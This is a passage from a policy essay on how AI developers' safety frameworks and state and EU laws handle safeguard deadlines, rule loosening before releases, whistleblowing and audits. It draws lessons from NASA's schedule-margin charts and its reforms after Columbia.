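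The EU code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of developers with the code lists oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance as separate roles. The separation matters because the manager who owns a late safeguard is badly placed to certify that it is finished.

Outside audits would be a stronger check, but California and New York both dropped them from their AI safety laws. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The final law only requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York left out both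 audits and whistleblower protection.

California kept some of that protection. A large developer must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and exclude contractors. Older California law still protects other employees who report violations.

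For lead times, the bigger limitation is what staff can report. Suppose an engineer sees half of a safeguard team move to a product launch in month 6. Nothing dangerous has happened yet, and nobody has broken a rule unless the framework promised that the team would stay. Anthropic's own policy may suit this case better, because its February 2026 update, released publicly in March, lets employees inquire informally about possible RSP violations, so they can raise a doubt before they have proof.

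### A freeze before release

Neither of the state laws bars a developer from loosening its framework just before a release. The EU code comes closest to such a ban by requiring a developer to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If this rule also covers revised versions, several revisions described earlier would have come too late, including RSP 2.2 and OpenAI's version 2. But the rule appears in the part of the code on creating a framework and isn't repeated in the part on updating one.

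A plain two-week freeze would also be clumsy. At Anthropic's 2026 release rate, roughly 42% of days would fall inside a freeze, and the company would often have to postpone harmless corrections. A simpler approach would let a developer publish a looser rule at any time but apply it only to models whose final tests begin afterwards. Stricter rules could apply at once.

A freeze on loosening rules shortly before a release would have been a small burden on Anthropic if, as it argued, the insiders excluded from its security standard hardly affected the risk from Opus 4 and its security already met the old standard. If a mistaken rule was holding up a harmless model, someone with no stake in the launch could grant an exception and publish it. But a developer could avoid the freeze by loosening its rules earlier. A short freeze would not have applied to RSP 3.0, the largest loosening of all, which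 came six weeks before a release.

### Counting the weeks that are left

Engineers have long had ways to tell when a project is using up its reserve too fast. NASA projects often use a burn-down chart, which plots the remaining schedule margin against the calendar, beside a line showing how much should remain. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the customary minimum has been about one month of margin for each year of work before final assembly and testing, and two months for each year during it.

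The other method comes from critical-chain project management, which the physicist and business writer Eliyahu Goldratt introduced in 1997. The team puts the spare time into one buffer at the end of the project instead of padding every task. It then plots the share of the buffer it has used against the share of the work it has completed. The chart has green, yellow and red zones that slope upwards, because having used half the buffer is a bad sign at the start of a project but a good one near the end. In yellow, the team prepares a plan to recover time, and in red it carries out the plan.

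Suppose a safeguard should take 50 weeks to build and the plan adds a 12-week buffer, so it is due in week 62. In week 29, the team has finished 40% of the work. That should have taken 20 weeks, so the team has used 9 weeks of the buffer and has 3 left.

| | Burn-down chart | Critical-chain chart |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Margin left with time left | Buffer used with work completed |
| Plan for this point | 12 × 33/62 = 6.4 weeks left | About 40% used |
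| Actual position | 3 weeks left | 9/12 = 75% used |
| Next step | Recover 3.4 weeks, or ask senior managers for a later date | Start the recovery plan now |

The burn-down result depends heavily on where the required-margin line is set. Under Goddard's lower standard of a month per year, 33 weeks of remaining time require only about 2.8 weeks of margin, and this project would just pass. The critical-chain chart, by contrast, would be red almost wherever the team drew the zones. That warning would be justified, because if the remaining 30 weeks of work slip at the same rate as the first 20, they will take 43.5 weeks and the safeguard will be ready 10.5 weeks late.

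A deadline tied to a capability can move, but both charts treat week 62 as fixed. If new tests suggest that the model will cross the threshold in week 58, the margin falls from 3 weeks to −1 without any delay in the work. A developer would have to redraw the chart whenever its forecast changed, and the forecasts that the EU code requires would be useful for this.

Managers still have to decide how to recover the time that a chart shows they have lost. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers restored the Node 2 margin by cutting tests. Dropping a safeguard's tests would turn the chart green without bringing the safeguard any closer to being ready, so its recovery plan should be limited to adding people, simplifying the work without weakening the protection, or delaying the release.

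### What NASA changed after Columbia

Before the accident, the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled much of the engineering and safety work, and could waive technical requirements. The investigators recommended transferring that power to an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the requirements and decide on every waiver. They also recommended a safety organisation with its own funding and a direct line to headquarters.

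NASA did much of this, though it took several years and a change of design. In 2003, it created an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. It then gave engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the programme managers' and the right to take disagreements to the head of the agency.

In 2005, the outside panel overseeing NASA's return to flight found that the agency had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again. Seven members added a harsher statement, complaining among other things that unrealistic early launch dates had shaped the repairs. The shuttle flew that July and again lost a large piece of foam, without serious damage. NASA then waited almost a year before the next flight.

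That flight tested the new arrangement. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that further delay would force later flights closer together before the fleet retired. The two officials accepted the decision because they thought the danger was to the vehicle rather than the crew, and the flight went well.

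The separate authority didn't stop the launch, and the schedule was still part of the argument. But the objection reached the top without being cut to two pages on the way, and one named person had to answer it in public. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without another loss. This is weaker evidence for the reforms than it appears, because at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was about 68%.

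At an AI developer, the equivalent would be an official who controls the thresholds and standards, has a separate budget and doesn't answer to whoever runs the launch. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's approval procedure is quite that independent. Anthropic's chief executive, who is responsible for both the launches and the company's revenue, also helps propose changes to the RSP.

### Which measures fit which cause

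A margin chart and a separate safety authority are best suited to countering drift, the gradual loss of margin. The chart makes the loss visible before it becomes a habit, and the authority gives someone a reason to object. The EU's changelogs also help, provided somebody reads several of them together. Staff channels are useful when the loss happens in judgements that aren't recorded in a changelog.

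A developer must be able to change bad rules without waiting for a crisis. The yearly reviews in all three laws help with this, especially the EU's, in which a developer has to list the times it didn't follow its framework and explain why. Outside reviewers can also judge whether a rule was unworkable or only inconvenient. If looser rules took effect only after a delay, developers could still fix bad rules but would have no advantage in loosening them just before a launch.

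The laws do least about competition. In the 8-week example, a fine had to be worth more than a tenth of the market to make waiting worthwhile, and California's maximum is far below that. A larger fine for breaking one's own rules could even make the problem worse. If developer A has promised 8 weeks and developer B has promised 2, A is fined for cutting to 2 weeks while B is not, so A would have done better to promise less. To remove that advantage, a regulator would have to hold both to the same minimum. Of the three texts, the EU's comes closest to setting one, by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework.
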